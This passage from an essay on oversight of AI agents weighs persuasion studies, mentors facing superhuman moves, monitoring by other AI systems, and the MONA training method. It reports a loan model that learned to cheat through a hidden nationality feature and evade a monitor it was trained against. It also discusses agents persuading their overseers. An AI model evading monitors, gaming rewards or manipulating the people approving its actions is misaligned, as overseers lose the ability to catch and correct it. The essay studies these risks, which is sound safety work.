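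These results are strong evidence about people but much weaker evidence about agents that ask for permission. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade, and the topics were political opinions, where a person loses nothing by changing her mind. A programmer deciding whether to let an agent delete a database has more to lose and can often check what it tells her. But knowledge seems to help only a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among better-informed people, compared with 7.0 among the less informed.

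The last row of the table suggests that designers could limit the length of an agent's requests as a precaution, if much of AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can produce. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the limits on length and speed together reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and a 50-word request may leave out a fact the mentor needs.

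### When the agent knows more

Asking for permission can also fail with an honest agent if the mentor can't judge what the agent proposes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in which the program played a move that top players thought was a blunder and only later recognized as brilliant. A mentor with a veto would probably have blocked the move.

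Suppose 98 per cent of an agent's proposals are right. Its mentor refuses 60 per cent of the wrong ones, but also 10 per cent of the right ones. With the payoffs from the first section, acting alone is worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8,

and asking for permission is worth

0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.4 × 50 − 2 = 6.4.

About 89 per cent of the mentor's refusals are mistakes. If the agent improves until 99.9 per cent of its proposals are right, that share rises above 99 per cent, and people will be tempted to stop consulting her. She can still be worth asking when errors are very harmful. With the original agent and a loss of 450 instead of 50, asking for permission is worth 3.2 and acting alone is worth 0.8.

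One answer to this problem is that the mentor need only be safe. Kosoy's agent, for example, can outdo a mediocre mentor who takes only safe actions and occasionally the best one. But a mentor who knows much less than the agent may never think of the best action. The agent may also bring her into situations where she no longer knows which actions are safe.

A second answer is to have other AI systems help the mentor. The best evidence in programming is Anthropic's test of Claude Code, where an automated check stopped more than six times as many planted commands as people did. But those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, and the agent had not learned to get around the check. In the loan experiment, the monitor was a copy of the model, but the model had trained against it and it missed almost everything. So an equally capable helper is not enough if training rewards the agent for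 getting past it.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss stronger helpers, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well an action will turn out. They point out that the mentor then has to worry about the helper's motives. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score for the loan model and would have no reason to mention the cheating.

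Training the mentor with AI may not close the gap either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' effect on people's opinions rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence about mentors, because persuading people is a different skill from judging plans.

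The third answer is that an agent held to its mentor's level can still be useful. It may be faster or cheaper than she is. It may even outperform her if, as Farquhar and colleagues argue, judging a plan is easier than producing one and carrying it out. Suppose she finds a good plan 30 per cent of the time but always recognizes one. An agent that plans no better than she does can show her ten independent plans, and at least one will be good 97 per cent of the time.

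This seems to contradict Cohen and Hutter's warning that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous plan, but the two cases differ in how she treats a plan she doesn't understand. A mentor who stops only what looks dangerous lets the harmful ten-step sequence go ahead. Under MONA, she should approve only steps that she can see are helpful, so she gives a low rating to a step with no obvious purpose. This stricter rule also excludes moves like AlphaGo's. The programming test supports it, since the model that learned only what its raters could foresee wrote better programs. The tuberculosis results for CoDoC show the rule's limits, since referring cases to radiologists added almost nothing to the software's accuracy where it was much better than they were.

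In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify the loss of performance. They saw it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't follow. How much performance is worth giving up depends on how well designers can measure success. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a move that wins is a good move even if nobody understands it. But when a company rewards an agent for profit, a plan nobody understands could be making money through excellent strategy or through fraud.
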